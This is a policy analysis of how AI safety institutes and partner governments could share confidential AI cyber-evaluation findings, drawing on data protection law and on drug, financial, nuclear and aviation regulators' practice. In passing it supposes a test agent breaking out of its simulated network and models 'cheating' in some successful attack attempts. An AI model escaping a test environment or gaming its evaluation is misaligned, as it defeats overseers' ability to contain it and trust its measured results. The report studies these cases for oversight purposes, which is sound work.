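Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, whether or not it is secret. The AI Act, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, leaves these rules in force. Companies and most public bodies in the EU follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Commission follows a separate regulation with nearly identical rules, and Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU.

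Most people would not expect to find personal data in a test of a model's hacking ability, but it can get there in several ways:

| Whose data | How it gets into the records | How easily the sender can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The developer supplies real conversations to show how people misuse a model | With difficulty, because people reveal who they are through details of their lives |
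| Study participants | Volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help | Easily, if only group averages are needed |
| People in the training data | The model repeats a real name, address or phone number | Easily, once a reviewer notices it |
| Outsiders | An agent breaks into a real system and copies files | With difficulty, because the testers may not know whose files they are |
| Staff | Names appear in logs and emails | Easily |

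Even model weights may contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case whether someone could extract the data. A government that sent a copy of the weights abroad might therefore have to follow data protection rules as well as export controls.

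### Sending personal data to another government

The simplest lawful way to send personal data abroad is under an adequacy decision, a formal finding that another country protects personal data well enough. In December 2025 the EU renewed its decision for Britain for six years, and Britain recognises the EU and its institutions in return. AISI and the Commission can therefore exchange personal data without special safeguards for the transfer, though they still need a lawful reason to share the data.

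The EU's decisions on three other members of the network, Canada, Japan and the United States, do not help government institutes. The decision on Canada covers only commercial organisations, the 2019 decision on Japan covers only businesses, and the decision on the United States covers companies that join a certification scheme. British law has largely the same limits for these countries, and neither Britain nor the EU appears to have made a decision on Kenya.

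Public authorities can instead provide the safeguards themselves, either by signing a binding treaty or by making a non-binding administrative arrangement that gives people enforceable rights. Under EU law, a data protection regulator must authorise non-binding arrangements. An exception also allows transfers that are necessary for important reasons of public interest. It could cover an urgent warning that had to name someone, but regulators interpret it narrowly and would not accept it as the basis for routine exchanges.

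Securities regulators have used an administrative arrangement since 2019 because the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, threatened their exchanges of evidence about fraud and insider trading. IOSCO, their international body, negotiated the arrangement with the EU's securities agency, and the European Data Protection Board gave a favourable opinion on it in February 2019. The arrangement supplements the regulators' wider agreement on exchanging information.

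Under the arrangement, a regulator sends only the personal data that the recipient needs for its official work. The recipient must keep the data secure and delete it when it no longer needs it. The recipient can generally share the data further only if the sender consents in writing and the new recipient provides the same safeguards. People can ask to see or correct their data, though a regulator may refuse if this would harm an investigation. They can also complain, and a sender that finds the recipient's response inadequate can suspend transfers. A group of participating regulators reviews how well the arrangement works.

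AI institutes could copy most of this arrangement. It was ready within a year of the GDPR taking effect, and its participants include the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so American agencies have accepted such terms before. The EU's data protection supervisor also authorised the EU's securities agency to use it. That is a helpful precedent for the AI Office, which answers to the same supervisor. But the securities regulators already had years of experience exchanging evidence, and AI institutes would start with much less.

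### How much of an obstacle is data protection?

AI institutes also need personal data much less than securities regulators do. An insider trading investigation needs the traders' names, but a report on a model's hacking ability rarely needs to identify anyone. Data protection law does not apply to truly anonymous information, so it does not restrict sharing a bare score or a one-sentence warning about a model.

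Transcripts need more care because deleting names may not make them anonymous. A user who mentions a rare illness and a small town may be easy to identify. Replacing names with codes is not always enough either, but in 2025 the EU's top court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people. The case concerned coded comments that an EU banking authority had sent to a consultancy. AISI could therefore keep the key to its codes and send the coded transcripts, provided the recipient couldn't identify anyone from the text itself. The ruling does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

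In the example case, the obstacle is small. AISI's simulated network should contain invented employees and files, so the main personal data in the transcripts would be the testers' names. AISI could send Canada and Japan a version without them. If the agent had broken out of the simulation and copied a real company's files, AISI would have to remove those files before sending the transcripts, which could take several of the ten days. Records of real users' conversations would be even harder to share, and the institutes would need an arrangement like the securities regulators' to exchange them regularly.

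## How do drug, financial and nuclear regulators exchange secrets?

Regulators of medicines, financial markets and nuclear power regularly share companies' confidential information with foreign counterparts. They usually share it under a legal power, check that the recipient can protect it, and limit how the recipient uses it. AI institutes could adopt many of these rules fairly quickly. But most of the rules assume that companies must give regulators information, whereas AI developers can usually stop providing it.

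### Drugs: consent and redaction

A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how it makes the product and let inspectors into its factories. It often gives similar material to regulators in Europe, Canada and Japan, so these agencies have a lot to compare. But a foreign official has no special right by default to see the FDA's files. *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives disclosure to such an official the same status as disclosure to "any member of the public", with some listed exceptions.

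One exception covers confidential commercial information. The foreign agency must state in writing that it has the authority to keep the information secret, and must promise not to release it unless the company agrees or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. The FDA also needs a reason to share, such as the company's consent or a finding that sharing would benefit public health, so a company cannot veto every exchange. The exception also covers company information in the FDA's own reports.

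Trade secrets about manufacturing methods have stronger protection. Until 2012, the FDA generally needed the company's written authorisation to send them abroad. The FDA's template letter, *Model Owner’s Authorization*, has the company name the product and the foreign agency that may see its secrets. Without such a letter, a visiting foreign scientist could still read trade secrets at the FDA's offices during a joint review. The scientist had to sign a confidentiality promise and have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry, and the FDA kept physical control of the documents.

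The FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing* explains that the FDA cannot share non-public information without the foreign agency's written promise, called a confidentiality commitment, but that this commitment never requires either side to share anything. The FDA can therefore refuse a request even from a partner that has met every condition.

For years, the FDA shared inspection reports with foreign regulators but blacked out so much that the reports were of little use. According to the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), regulators sometimes redact too much because they fear liability. A foreign agency that could not follow the inspectors' reasoning often had to inspect the factory itself. The redactions also protected little when the company had already given the foreign agency the same secrets.

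Some drug regulators ask the company for a foreign agency's report instead of asking the agency. Australia's regulator offers a faster review of medicines that certain foreign agencies have already assessed, but only if the company supplies the unredacted reports. Switzerland's regulator accepts redacted reports, but works more slowly and often charges more. An AI institute could likewise ask a developer for the full report that AISI had given the developer.

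### The 2012 law and the 2017 commitment

In 2012, Congress gave the FDA a limited power to share trade secrets without the company's permission. The U.S. Code sets these conditions:

- The FDA commissioner must certify that the foreign government has the legal authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and cannot delegate this decision.
- The foreign government must promise in writing to keep the information secret unless the company permits disclosure or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.
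- Secrets from factory inspections may go only to a government that could obtain them under its own powers, and only for civil regulation.
- Other trade secrets may go to a certified government as part of an investigation, or to alert it that it may need to start one. The FDA must have reasonable grounds to believe that a drug is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

The law also lets the FDA refuse freedom-of-information requests for certain drug information that a foreign government volunteers on condition of secrecy. The two governments must agree how long this protection lasts. If they don't, it ends within 36 months. The FDA cannot use it to withhold information from Congress or defy a court order.

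In August 2017, the FDA, the European Commission's health department and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced that they would use the new power. The FDA commissioner had certified both EU bodies, and they signed a commitment that the FDA has published. Under this commitment, they may use trade secrets from inspections only for civil and administrative regulation. If a court or parliament tries to obtain the FDA's information, they must tell the FDA promptly, unless this would harm the inquiry. They must also report any change in EU law that would affect the commitment.

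The commitment controls onward sharing by category, so nobody has to ask permission for each document. The EU bodies may pass the FDA's information to a national regulator that has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same material, and they must tell the FDA promptly when they pass on trade secrets. Because each national regulator needed its own arrangement, the FDA had to sign an agreement with each EU country before that country could receive unredacted inspection reports (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*). Signing so many agreements was laborious, but it let the FDA decide which countries could receive its confidential information.

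The EU's confidentiality commitments to the FDA are not legally binding, and the main penalty for a breach is that the FDA may stop sharing. Under the FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), a foreign partner must report a suspected leak within one day of discovering it. The FDA can then suspend sharing, ask whoever received the information to destroy it, and propose ending the commitment. Passing the information to another office of the same government is also a breach if the commitment does not cover that office.

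Drug regulators share a good deal of confidential information under these rules. The FDA holds regular confidential discussions with foreign agencies in groups called clusters. The cancer cluster, which began in 2004, discusses medicines that the agencies are still reviewing. In the drug safety cluster, regulators from the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia and Switzerland can learn of the FDA's plans before it announces them.

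It is harder to know how much good these exchanges do. Lutter and Zorn (2016), both former FDA officials, found in *Improving Regulatory Cooperation* that the FDA published its agreements with foreign regulators but no meaningful information about how it carried them out. They describe one useful informal exchange. Before the FDA announced in 2008 that food from cloned animals was safe, its officials knew through back channels that the EU's food safety agency would probably agree. This advance notice reassured the US government about the finding, even without the full report.

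### The hack of the European Medicines Agency

In late 2020, hackers broke into the EMA while it was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines. They got into only one IT application, according to the EMA, but it held documents belonging to companies, including some about the vaccine that Pfizer had developed with the German company BioNTech. Pfizer's *Statement on EMA Cyberattack* stressed that the documents had been on the agency's server and that nobody had breached either company's systems.

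*The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal BMJ, reports that more than 40 megabytes of material stolen from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) appeared on the dark web, and that anonymous senders emailed copies to journalists and academics. The individual emails were authentic, but the EMA found that the hackers had combined selected messages from different users and added titles, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

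A thief could do the same with an AI test, removing the failed attempts from a transcript to make a model look far more dangerous than it was. AISI might then have to publish the genuine record to prove that the transcript had been altered. Before sending a transcript abroad, AISI should keep an exact copy and sign it digitally, so that it can show which version is real.

The EMA continued its assessments on schedule, and the EU authorised Pfizer's vaccine that December. The companies needed the agency's approval to sell vaccines in the EU, whatever they thought of its security. If hackers stole an AI developer's documents from AISI, the developer could withhold its next model from the institute.

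### Finance: requests between securities regulators

Securities regulators investigating crimes such as insider trading often need evidence from banks in other countries. They once relied on a patchwork of agreements between pairs of countries. In 2002 IOSCO, their international body, introduced a multilateral memorandum that any qualified regulator could sign. It is not a treaty and does not override national law, so each signatory needs powers under its own law to collect records for a foreign regulator and hand them over.

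IOSCO checks those powers before it admits a regulator. Applicants describe their laws in detail, and experts from other regulators review the answers. A-Team Insight describes an early round in which Iceland, the Maldives, Saudi Arabia and Syria passed, and two other regulators had closed gaps found in earlier reviews. There were 67 full signatories at about that time. Another 43 jurisdictions had been checked but still had legal obstacles to remove, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct*. The number of signatories later reached 97 of 125 eligible members, according to Markets Media's *IOSCO tightens cross border cooperation*, and is now about 130. IOSCO made signing a condition of full membership, which created a strong incentive for jurisdictions to change their laws.

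Signatories can request records of share trades, bank and brokerage accounts, and the people who really own them. Signatories cannot refuse a request because of bank secrecy. The requesting regulator must explain what it is investigating and why it needs the records. It may use them for that purpose and for related enforcement, including criminal prosecution, but needs the sender's consent for anything else. If a court orders it to disclose the records, it must tell the sender and claim any legal exemption available.

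A regulator can refuse a request that would require it to break its country's law, that does not follow the memorandum's terms, or that conflicts with the public interest or essential national interests. It can also refuse if its country has already begun criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts.

IOSCO approved an enhanced version of its multilateral memorandum of understanding in March 2017. *IOSCO EMMOU*, from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, explains that signatories can also obtain auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, compel people to attend interviews, and provide guidance on freezing assets. The older memorandum remains in force for regulators that have not moved to the new one. In May 2025, Kenya, Malaysia and Spain joined the 27 signatories of the enhanced version, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs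 IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU*. Kenya's regulator can therefore exchange sensitive financial evidence even though the country is outside the main intelligence-sharing arrangements.

Regulators use the 2002 memorandum heavily. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* reports that exchanges of information rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. Part of the increase is due to more regulators signing, and the figures do not show how long requests took or how many led to a penalty. Still, regulators would probably not have sent thousands of requests a year if they rarely got useful answers.

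### Finance: supervisory colleges

Bank supervisors need to exchange information continuously, even when no one suspects a crime. For large international banks, they do this in supervisory colleges, standing groups of the authorities that oversee the same bank in different countries. The supervisor from the bank's home country normally leads the group. Members discuss the bank's capital, its main risks and what they would do if it got into trouble.

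National laws give regulators the power to share. American bank regulators may give foreign supervisors information from bank examinations if doing so serves a supervisory purpose and does not harm US interests. Where necessary, they must first obtain a promise of confidentiality. EU law lets supervisors from outside the EU join a supervisory college if their secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's. An EU supervisor may pass information from another member state's authority to a country outside the EU only with that authority's express agreement.

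The colleges have a mixed record. Supervisors formed an early one in the late 1980s for BCCI, a bank operating in many countries, but the bank's huge fraud continued until they closed it in 1991. In 2008, during the financial crisis, the G20 called for colleges for all major cross-border banks. Colleges make it easier for supervisors to meet, but supervisors still have reasons to withhold bad news. If the home supervisor admits that a bank is in trouble, other countries may stop money from leaving its local branches, which could make the trouble worse.

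A small country can also be left with the least information. Many supervisory colleges have a core group that receives more than the other members, and the countries in it tend to be those most important to the bank. But a branch that is tiny for the bank may hold a large share of a small country's savings. Kenya could face the same problem with AI, because its market matters little to an American developer but its hospitals and banks may depend on the developer's model.

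### Nuclear: exchanges about safety

Nuclear regulators widely exchange information about reactor safety, but keep it separate from anything that could help someone build a bomb. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has arrangements with more than 40 foreign counterparts to exchange inspection findings, technical studies and reports of equipment failures. The sender marks any company secrets. The recipient may show these secrets to its contractors and to government departments concerned with the subject, but needs the sender's approval to circulate them more widely.

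Either side can refuse to share something if its law or policy forbids it, and the arrangements exclude technology that would help spread nuclear weapons. The NRC's rules let it withhold information that a foreign source submitted in confidence. The NRC publishes many of its arrangements but apparently not how often its partners use them, so the arrangements' record is hard to judge.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, relies on confidential peer review. About every three years, each member country writes a report on the safety of its nuclear power plants. The others send written questions, and they all meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The treaty keeps those discussions confidential so that officials can speak frankly. It also lets countries withhold information that their own law protects, such as commercial secrets. If a country marks information as confidential,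 others may use it only for the purpose it was provided for.

The convention requires countries to report but does not penalize them for poor safety. Japan took part in several rounds before the 2011 Fukushima accident without correcting the plant's inadequate tsunami protection. Many countries publish their reports and answers, but outsiders cannot know whether officials pressed each other hard enough in the meetings.

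Another nuclear treaty requires a country to notify others promptly if an accident could send dangerous radiation across their borders. Governments agreed on it five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not announce until monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. A country can mark some details as confidential, but it cannot delay the warning to check how well each recipient keeps secrets. AI has no equivalent treaty, although this one applies only after an accident, while AISI finds dangers before anyone has been harmed.

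### Nuclear: safeguards inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not secretly use civilian material for weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept these inspections, known as safeguards. The standard agreement requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. With narrow exceptions, the IAEA may not give what it learns to other countries. It can give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as safeguards require.

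Countries can object to particular inspectors, and can show especially sensitive designs on their own premises rather than send copies to the IAEA in Vienna. Other governments mainly see the IAEA's conclusions, such as its annual statement naming the countries where it found no sign of missing nuclear material. They accept these conclusions without seeing the underlying records, partly because an international organisation with its own inspectors did the work. The network of AI institutes has no inspectors, so its members would have to trust another government.

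Information is harder to keep secret once it reaches the IAEA's board, which has 35 member countries. News agencies often obtain the agency's confidential reports on Iran within hours of the board receiving them. Iran has also accused the agency of letting sensitive information reach its enemies, which the agency denies. Even an unproven suspicion gives a country a reason, or an excuse, to cooperate less.

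### What AI institutes could copy

In all three fields, laws or treaties set out when officials may share secrets. A statute could set similar rules for CAISI. The Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosures that the law does not authorise, so an express power to warn certain governments would protect the officials who used it. Britain could give AISI a similar power that overrides the duty of confidence in defined cases. To avoid driving developers away, legislators could copy only the part of the 2012 law that lets the FDA alert foreign governments to serious dangers.

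Checks on recipients would be the easiest part to adopt, because they concern the institute rather than the model, and their results would remain useful for many models. Britain could find out now whether Canada, Japan, the Commission and Kenya can store a transcript securely, refuse a freedom-of-information request for it and report a leak within a day. New institutes might struggle to show the "demonstrated ability" that the FDA requires, but they could build a record by first handling less sensitive material, such as private test questions. Checking would also be fairer to Kenya than assuming it cannot keep a secret.

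The network may be too informal to sign for its members. The FDA, for example, accepts commitments only from governments and from organisations established by law, treaty or other governmental action. IOSCO uses a standard text that each regulator signs for itself. A similar text would spare the network's ten members from negotiating up to 45 separate agreements.

Purpose limits could reassure a developer that fears a fine from the Commission. An agreement might allow recipients to use a finding to defend networks and improve their own tests, but not to punish the developer or plan cyberattacks. These limits would be difficult to enforce, but the FDA's rule on sharing with other offices of the same government would help. Under such a rule, Canada's institute could receive a transcript but would not be free to pass it to Canada's signals intelligence agency.

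All three fields have originator control, meaning that the body that supplied the information decides who else may receive it. This need not be slow, because the originator can give permission in advance. The FDA, for example, lets the EU bodies forward its reports to any national regulator that has made the required commitment. AISI could likewise agree a list of governments with the developer and let Canada forward findings to any of them.

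AI institutes would have to put an expiry date on the test results they share, which regulators in the other fields rarely need to do. A factory usually changes slowly, so an inspection report can remain useful for a year or more. Even so, the National Academies warn that another country can rely on the report only if the company sells the same version of the drug there. An AI model can change within days, so AISI should identify the exact version it tested, and the developer should have to tell AISI about later changes so that AISI can correct its warning.

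### Why the comparison may mislead

Sceptics could argue that these rules work only because the regulators already have power over companies. The FDA can give the EU secrets from a factory inspection only because the EU could obtain them anyway, so the company loses little. Among the four partners in the example case, only the Commission has comparable powers over developers, and those may not cover unreleased models. IOSCO's screening would be even harder to pass, because it requires regulators to have the power to compel people to provide records. AISI lacks that power, so it would not qualify to join an AI version of IOSCO's memorandum.

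The secrets also differ in how easily they can be misused. Someone who steals a drug's manufacturing method still needs a factory to use it, and a bank's trading records mostly interest its rivals and customers. A criminal could use a transcript of a successful cyberattack the same day. Nuclear regulators hold secrets this dangerous, but they exclude the worst of them from their ordinary exchanges. On this view, AI institutes should follow the secrecy rules for weapons rather than those for medicines.

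National rivalry also matters more in AI. A government's security agencies may see a model's hacking ability as a weapon as well as a danger, while drug regulators rarely want to use another country's medicines against it. A well-drafted confidentiality commitment would not have prevented the White House's request in September to keep new models from AISI.

These objections are persuasive about how much information AI institutes would get. No agreement between governments can make a developer provide access, and the thousands of requests between securities regulators are not evidence that AI institutes would exchange nearly as much. The objections are weaker once AISI has a finding. Canada's ability to protect a transcript does not depend on how AISI obtained the model, and the FDA's rules on leaks would work just as well for information given voluntarily. Drug regulators have also long used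 company consent, so AI institutes could use a standard authorisation letter without any new law.

The choice of model would decide who heard about the simulated attack:

| Rule that AI institutes might copy | Canada and Japan | European Commission | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule for secrets from drug inspections | No, because they cannot demand the information themselves | Perhaps, if its powers cover unreleased models | No, for the same reason as Canada and Japan |
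| US rule for alerts about dangerous drugs | Yes, if Britain has certified them | Yes, if Britain has certified it | Yes, if Britain has certified it |
| Nuclear rule for accidents that cross borders | A prompt warning, without the confidential details | The same warning | The same warning |

AISI could combine the last two approaches by sending the one-sentence warning to all four partners at once and the transcripts only to those that had already passed a check. Ten days before release would be too late to start certifying Kenya, so Britain would have to do that before it had anything urgent to share.

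## Can a government rely on another government's tests?

A government can sensibly act on another's AI test if it knows which version of the model the testers used, how they tested it and how certain the result is. A short summary rarely includes all of this, so it may justify a warning but not a major decision such as blocking a product. Medicines regulators have relied on each other's work for years, but they first spent a long time checking each other's competence, and most kept the right to decide for themselves.

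### Work-sharing, reliance and recognition

In its guidance for medicines regulators, the World Health Organization, or WHO (2021), defines three ways for one authority to use another's work. AI institutes could use them too:

| | What the second authority does | An AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Work-sharing | Does part of a joint assessment, then makes its own decision | Japan analyses transcripts of tests that Britain ran |
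| Reliance | Gives "significant weight" to the other authority's assessment, but makes its own decision and answers for it | Canada warns its banks after reading AISI's report |
| Recognition | Accepts the other authority's decision without assessing the product again | Kenya bars any model that the EU has withdrawn from its market |

Recognition usually requires a binding law or agreement. It also requires a decision that another government can recognise, and AISI and CAISI do not approve or reject models. The international network's joint exercises were work-sharing. In the example case, the four partners could rely on AISI's finding but not recognise it.

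WHO says an authority that relies on another's assessment should always check that the product is the same one its partner assessed. It should preferably use the original assessment rather than another relying authority's opinion, so Kenya would do better to use AISI's own report than Canada's account of it. It also needs staff who can judge foreign evidence. WHO insists that reliance "does not imply dependence", but without such staff, a regulator's reliance would be hard to distinguish from dependence.

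### What made it work for medicines

RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, gives two examples that involve the United States: the US-EU agreement on factory inspections and Project Orbis, a programme for reviewing cancer drugs.

The inspection agreement took about two decades to work. The United States and the EU signed the original in 1998 but did not fully implement the part on medicines, because the FDA had not established that every EU country's inspectors were as good as its own. From 2014, FDA staff observed audits of the European inspectorates. The two sides revised the agreement in 2017, and that November the FDA began to recognise inspections by eight EU countries. It accepted the last EU country in July 2019. The two sides recognise only each other's inspections, so each still decides separately whether to approve a medicine. Each can also still inspect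 a factory itself.

Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, is faster because it requires less of regulators. A company applies to several countries' regulators at about the same time, and they discuss their reviews but make their own decisions. In the first case, the American, Australian and Canadian agencies approved a treatment for cancer of the womb lining on the same day. In the project's first year, companies submitted 60 applications for 16 projects, and the agencies granted 38 approvals. The arrangement resembles the parallel tests that CAISI and AISI ran in 2024. But drug companies join to get quick approval in several markets. AI developers have less to gain, because most countries don't require approval to release a model.

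Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has had an International Recognition Procedure since January 2024. A company with an approval from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States can ask the MHRA to use that regulator's assessment. The MHRA aims to decide the simplest cases in 60 days and others in 110. Despite its name, the procedure is mostly what WHO would call reliance, because the MHRA makes its own targeted assessment and can refuse. RAPS reports that the MHRA uses the procedure partly because it is short of resources. The international forum of medical device regulators, IMDRF (2026), gives the same reason for its own guidance on reliance.

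In all three arrangements, the regulators already worked in similar ways, which IMDRF (2024) considers an important advantage. They had common manufacturing standards, and companies sent them much the same evidence. AI institutes have had shared guidance on automated tests only since July 2026, and they have none yet on how to interpret results.

The OECD's system for chemical safety data may be a better model for them. If a laboratory in one member country follows the agreed test guidelines and standards of laboratory practice, the other members accept its data but can draw their own conclusions. Japan could likewise accept AISI's count of successful attacks while disagreeing with AISI about how dangerous the AI model was.

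### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also rely on each other. The country where a manufacturer is based certifies a new aircraft, and other countries check selected points instead of repeating the whole process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and regulators in Europe and elsewhere accepted it.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA for assessment as a complete system. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA received fragmented information about it. The FAA had also delegated much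 of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA were therefore relying partly on Boeing. Their own checks didn't help, because they focused on features that the FAA and Boeing had identified as new or important. This trust broke down after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after that, both before the FAA did. Europe's regulator then insisted on its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

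AISI is less exposed to this kind of failure in one respect, since it runs its own tests instead of reviewing the developer's. But it too learns about a model mostly from the company that made it, and a developer that changed the model late might not tell AISI. A partner that relied on AISI would then repeat its mistake. Some reliance still makes sense, because few countries could certify an airliner from scratch and most could not test an advanced AI model thoroughly. But the case is a reason to ask how the first authority knows what it reports.

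### Is it the same model?

Which version of a model was tested matters a great deal. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, that the earlier version had never finished. Luck could explain the rise from three to six, but the success on the second simulation makes a real improvement likely.

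The two versions had the same name, and people confused them. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that some public comparisons used the early version, which was about as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also reported that the version Anthropic gave to outside organisations was much better at exploiting software flaws. A government that relied on AISI's first result would therefore have underestimated the model in use.

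The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance that hosting companies may limit how much text a model can consider at once, or compress its weights to save money. It recommends recording the model version, the host and whether safeguards were on. The safeguards matter because if AISI found the attack in a model without them, ordinary customers might not be able to repeat it, but someone who had stolen the weights could.

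### Did the testers use comparable methods?

Testers can get different scores from the same model and questions. In the network's pilot exercise, three institutes gave Llama 3.1 a public reading test. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. A government with an alarm threshold of 80 would have reacted only if it relied on the American result.

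Some differences in test results come from mistakes. After the teams found the cause of the gap between their arithmetic scores, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. A partner that saw only the first score could not have known it was too low.

The computing power that testers allow makes an even larger difference in cyber tests. They usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested completed the 32-step attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An institute that stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens would have reported, in good faith, that no model could complete the attack.

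The same research estimated the longest tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The estimate rose from roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 14 hours at 50 million. More computing power doesn't always help. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. But *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced AISI's network attack simulation, found no such plateau on that simulation.

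A partner government can therefore learn little from a single score unless it also knows the computing budget used in the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results at several budgets and comparing models at the same ones. Reporting several budgets would also help a government worried about a particular kind of attacker, because a criminal gang may have thousands of dollars to spend on computing and a hostile state much more.

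### Does the result apply at home?

Before relying on a foreign assessment, medicines regulators ask whether local conditions differ. A drug that keeps well in Sweden may spoil in a hotter country. For AI, the conditions that may differ are languages, computer systems and likely attackers.

In the pilot, Llama performed much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. An English test might therefore overstate how useful a model would be to a criminal who works in Swahili. It might also miss safeguard failures that occur only in Swahili, which the network's second exercise looked for. Kenya can contribute to such work even if it lacks the staff and computers to run large cyber tests.

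The results also depend on the simulated network. AISI's had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests also started with the attacker already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That finding is probably more useful to a small Kenyan company than to a large Japanese bank with its own security team.

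### Six successes in twenty attempts

Suppose AISI tells Canada only that the model's ability to attack a company network is "moderate". Canada has decided to raise the alarm if the model would succeed more than 40% of the time. AISI based the label on 6 successes in 20 attempts, or 30%, which seems safely below the threshold.

It isn't, because 20 attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. A model that really succeeds 45% of the time could easily have an unlucky run and manage only six. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate this uncertainty, gives a range of plausible success rates:

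(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.3), *n* is the number of attempts (20) and *z* is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 15% to 52%. If testers calculated an interval this way after every test, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Canada's threshold of 40% is well inside this interval, so Canada can't tell from the result whether the model's true rate is above or below the threshold. Canada couldn't discover this uncertainty from the label "moderate" alone, because it can't calculate an interval from a label.

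More information could settle the matter. The table shows what would happen if AISI ran 80 more attempts, or read the transcripts and found that the model had cheated in some of its successes:

| What AISI adds | Total | 95% interval | Above 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 20 | 14.5% to 51.9% | Unclear |
| Two successes were cheating | 4 of 20 | 8.1% to 41.6% | Unclear |
| Three successes were cheating | 3 of 20 | 5.2% to 36.0% | Probably not |
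| 80 more attempts, 24 of them successful | 30 of 100 | 21.9% to 39.6% | Probably not |
| 80 more attempts, 44 of them successful | 50 of 100 | 40.4% to 59.6% | Probably |

Even after 100 attempts, Canada would be uncertain if between 31 and 49 had succeeded. The further the true success rate is from the threshold, the fewer attempts AISI needs.

Extra attempts are fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt at one of AISI's shorter cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, 80 more attempts would cost about $800. The network simulation allows up to twice as many tokens, so attempts at it would probably cost more, but the total would still be small for a government. Time and access are harder to get than money in the last ten days before a release.

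The interval accounts only for chance variation, assuming that the attempts are independent and the settings stay the same. It would not show whether AISI had set the token limit too low. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If AISI got its 6 successes with a low token limit, Canada should ask for results with a higher one before it asks for more attempts.

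Canada could therefore ask AISI for only the number of successes and attempts, the exact model version, the state of the safeguards, the token limit, and whether someone has checked the successful transcripts for cheating. This information wouldn't show anyone how to carry out the attack, although the developer might still object to AISI sharing it before the model launches.

How much certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Asking banks to install their software updates this week takes little effort, so Kenya could reasonably do that based on 6 successes in 20. Blocking the model would be expensive if the alarm were false, so a government considering it should wait for better evidence or run its own test.

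### Has any government relied on a foreign AI test?

Singapore comes closest to relying on another government's tests. On 5 May 2026 its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that the government could not test Mythos because it had no access to it. The government was judging the risk from published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies, and was working with partners who had access. The same day, Singapore's cybersecurity agency wrote to the boards of all organisations that run critical computer systems, asking them to review their defences.

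The ministry did not name the evaluations. AISI's was the most prominent government evaluation, so Singapore probably used it, but Singapore's letter might have been the same without it. The ministry also told parliament that GPT-5.5's cyber abilities were comparable to Mythos's. If it based this on published scores, it may have used results for the early version of Mythos, which Epoch AI later found to be much weaker than the version in use. Any mistake did little harm, since Singapore was telling organisations to strengthen their defences against all such models.

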